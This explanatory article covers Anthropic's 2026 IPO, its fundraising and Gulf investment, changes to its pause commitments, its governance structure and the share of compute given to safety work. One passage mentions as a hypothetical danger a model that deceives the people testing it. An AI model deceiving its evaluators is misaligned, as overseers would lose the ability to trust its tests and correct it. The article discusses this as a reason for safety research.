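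About 87% of the revenue Anthropic has ever reported has yet to go through a full audit. Audited revenue was $41mn in 2023, the company's first year of commercial sales, $386mn in 2024 and $4.6bn in 2025, or $5bn in all. The prospectus reports another $33.2bn for the first nine months of 2026, but it contains only interim accounts for that period. Anthropic is legally responsible for those figures. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

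### The flotation

Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO in June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. Tully then put the expected valuation at $1.8tn to $2tn. Expectations fell over the next two weeks, at one point to about $1tn, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the company at up to $1.4tn.

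Demand was stronger than that. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81bn. It was the largest IPO on record, ahead of SpaceX's, which raised $75bn in June. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares and received roughly $79bn before fees. About $4.8bn of that came from pricing the shares $5 above the top of the range.

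The price was above the proposed range but well below what Tully had reported in October, so it is hard to call it a clear success or failure. Some of the demand came from investors with other ties to Anthropic. Parekh reported that businesses in the AI chip supply chain planned to invest $26bn, and some of them stand to gain from Anthropic's spending on computing.

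## Anthropic's need for money and its safety mission

In its prospectus, Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In an earlier announcement, it described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". Neither statement mentions growth, but the company had raised $141bn before its IPO, and its leaders say the mission requires money on that scale.

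They reason that safety researchers need to study the most capable models because the worst dangers, such as a model that deceives the people testing it, may appear only in those models. Building them takes more compute than donors are likely to pay for, so the builder needs paying customers and, until revenue covers the costs, investors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that if one leading company shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, it raises the standard for the whole industry. He calls this the "race to the top". In October 2026 he said that this works only for a company at the frontier, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

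The argument is weakest where it moves from studying powerful models to building them, because researchers can also study models that someone else has built. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) recounts how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent several months in 2026 inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR could do this only because Anthropic let it in. The case for having a safety-minded company at the frontier therefore depends mostly on what that company does with its position, including whom it lets in.

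Amodei's claim about influence is hard to test. Other AI companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that they may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure.

In early 2025 Anthropic's compute bill exceeded its revenue, so it could not have kept up without investors. By the time of the IPO its revenue covered that bill, and it needed new capital mainly to pay for the much larger amounts of compute it had promised to buy.

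### The Gulf money dispute

Amodei made the argument most bluntly in a message telling staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Wired published the message on 21 July 2025, and the Economist column *The dark horse of AI labs* then cited Wired's report. Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and said he was not happy about it. But he said the Gulf had $100bn or more to invest, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

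The message caused a dispute because Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, and in 2024 Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. Amodei distinguished owning shares from controlling technology. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, since a government could seize or exploit them, but he thought a purely financial stake would give an investor little power.

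He also saw the flaw in this answer, which is that an investor who might put money into the next round has some influence even without a vote. He worried that the largest sums might come with requests. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to requests, and to refuse any that investors made.

Six weeks later Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among the significant investors in its $13bn September round. It did not say how much the fund invested, and the fund did not lead the round. No public evidence shows that Qatar asked for anything beyond shares. Anthropic has meanwhile refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei counts among the decisions that lost it business. Anthropic has thus been fairly consistent about restricting authoritarian states' use of its technology, but it changed its position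 on accepting their money, and Amodei gave the cost of competing as the reason.

### What a pause would cost

Critics think money will affect larger decisions in the same way. Dubach describes Anthropic as a laboratory that set out to raise its rivals' standards and, five years later, was among the most aggressive in building larger models. Investors pay for expected growth, and many of Anthropic's bills are fixed, so a delay would reduce its revenue without saving much money. Early evidence that a model is dangerous will probably be ambiguous. Everyone with a stake in the company would then have a reason to interpret it favourably, and the company could carry on when it should stop even if everyone acted in good faith.

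The IPO left Anthropic with about $210bn on hand. Even if it spent on compute at three times its rate in the second quarter of 2026, that would pay for about three years of compute with no revenue, and it could keep selling its existing models while it paused training new ones. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause training for a year. A long pause would be unaffordable because its firm commitments are more than three times its cash, and many customers can leave for a better model with little notice.

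Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic will accept such costs is its handling of Mythos, a class of models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and released one for general use. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote in a post that listed nine commercially costly safety decisions. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had accused the company of "still not really engaging with the heart" of criticism over a leaked AI safety bill.

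Anthropic delayed the general release of its strongest model, but it could easily bear the delay. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, even though that model was not on general sale. A delay while sales were falling would be a harder test of its commitment to safety.

The company's dispute with the Pentagon came closer to such a test. The US Department of Defense wanted broader rights to use Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other government contractors. Anthropic kept its limits even though it knew it could lose customers.

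Changes to Anthropic's safety policy are evidence for the other side. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 version no longer commits it to pausing regardless of what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says it would pause if other laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the prospectus.

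Critics attributed the change to commercial pressure, as it came in the same month as a $30bn funding round. No public evidence shows that investors asked for it. Kaplan's reason is also serious. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so a company that holds back may keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for only a few months. But any company in the race, including the least careful, could give the same reason, and a promise that depends on competitors does little to restrain a company while they keep developing their models.

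Anthropic may need the missing promise soon. In November 2026 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra explains that this means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and she reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's prospectus puts AI-driven AI research at the core of its business plan, and that the company warns there that it will lose to its rivals without such research. Kaplan insists that this research must stay under human oversight. These positions are compatible, but oversight takes time, and Anthropic has told its shareholders that falling behind would be ruinous.

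### Who controls the company

One of Anthropic's legal defences against pressure from investors is its status as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The status protects directors who give up profit for safety, but the law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so a member of the public who thinks the company is reckless cannot.

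Anthropic decided early on that this status was not enough. After its third main funding round, in 2023, it created a special class of stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic wanted directors to have "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public interest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock the company had by the time of the IPO.

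| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Together, at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
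| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |

Outside investors therefore cannot vote down a pause. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 9% of the company at the IPO valuation, but their single Class F share outvotes everyone else. If no majority of the founders agrees, that share follows the Class A vote, so a split would let public investors decide general matters. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

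The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked investors to approve this before the flotation, and that they accepted. Founder control is common among technology companies, though Anthropic's trust is more unusual. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

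The trust could at first choose one of five directors. It would gain more seats as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Raising more money could therefore increase the trust's power. Kingston, a business ethics professor, writes that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

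The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They could refuse to reappoint directors who ignored a danger but could not order the company to stop training a model.

Even the trust's power over directors is limited. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. Under the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

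This protects Anthropic from outsiders, but founders and employees have money at stake too. At the IPO price each founder's shares were worth about $20bn. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4bn. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares.

OpenAI's experience shows how much influence employees can have. Its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of its 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most, and many joined because of it. But if they opposed a pause, the trust would have few ways to resist them.

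Mowshowitz also describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports this description. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They can tell whether a board is doing its job, but they would probably need outside advice to judge whether a particular model was safe.

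Going public does not force Anthropic to tell the public much about the risks its AI poses to them. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. But Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The prospectus focuses on investors mostly because securities law requires a company to warn the people buying its shares.

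### Safety's share of computing

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He said that if this gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and developers used the time to make them safer, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). In a joint slowdown, Anthropic would no longer have to fear losing customers to a rival that kept going, but it would still have to pay its computing bills.

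Days later, on 17 September, Anthropic published figures showing that safety work took about 6% of the compute it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6% figure excludes salaries and the compute that serves customers, so it isn't a share of total spending. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would be lower, but its share of the research budget could be higher, because some safety research needs many people and few chips. The figure also covers only one week in July, which is weak evidence for the whole year. Still, 6% is low for a company that justifies building frontier models partly by the need to study their safety.

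Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* said the company would expect its figures to change if laboratories coordinated a slowdown. That fits its position that competition limits what it can do alone. But Anthropic largely decides for itself how to divide its research compute. It could double safety's share to 12% without anyone else's agreement, leaving 88% for everything else. The company also promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would let outsiders check such numbers.

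Coordination had made some progress by December. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In reply, Anthropic released its own record of that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

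### How the FT has treated the question

The FT has addressed the conflict between money and mission mainly in its longer pieces. Madhumita Murgia profiled Anthropic before its flotation. In May 2026 the paper's podcast *Tech Tonic* considered whether the company's concern for safety could survive its growth, with Christina Criddle, an AI correspondent in San Francisco, as the main analyst. StationLM's *FT Tech Tonic*, an automated summary of the episode, lists Anthropic's safety research, the Mythos model and the Pentagon dispute among its subjects. It also notes that Amodei was described as intensely focused on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He could therefore want both safety and speed, which makes it harder to blame investors alone for the company's pace.

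Tabby Kinder has made no known public statement about Anthropic's safety mission. Her reporting on data-centre debt does not indicate whether she thinks the company should be building frontier models.
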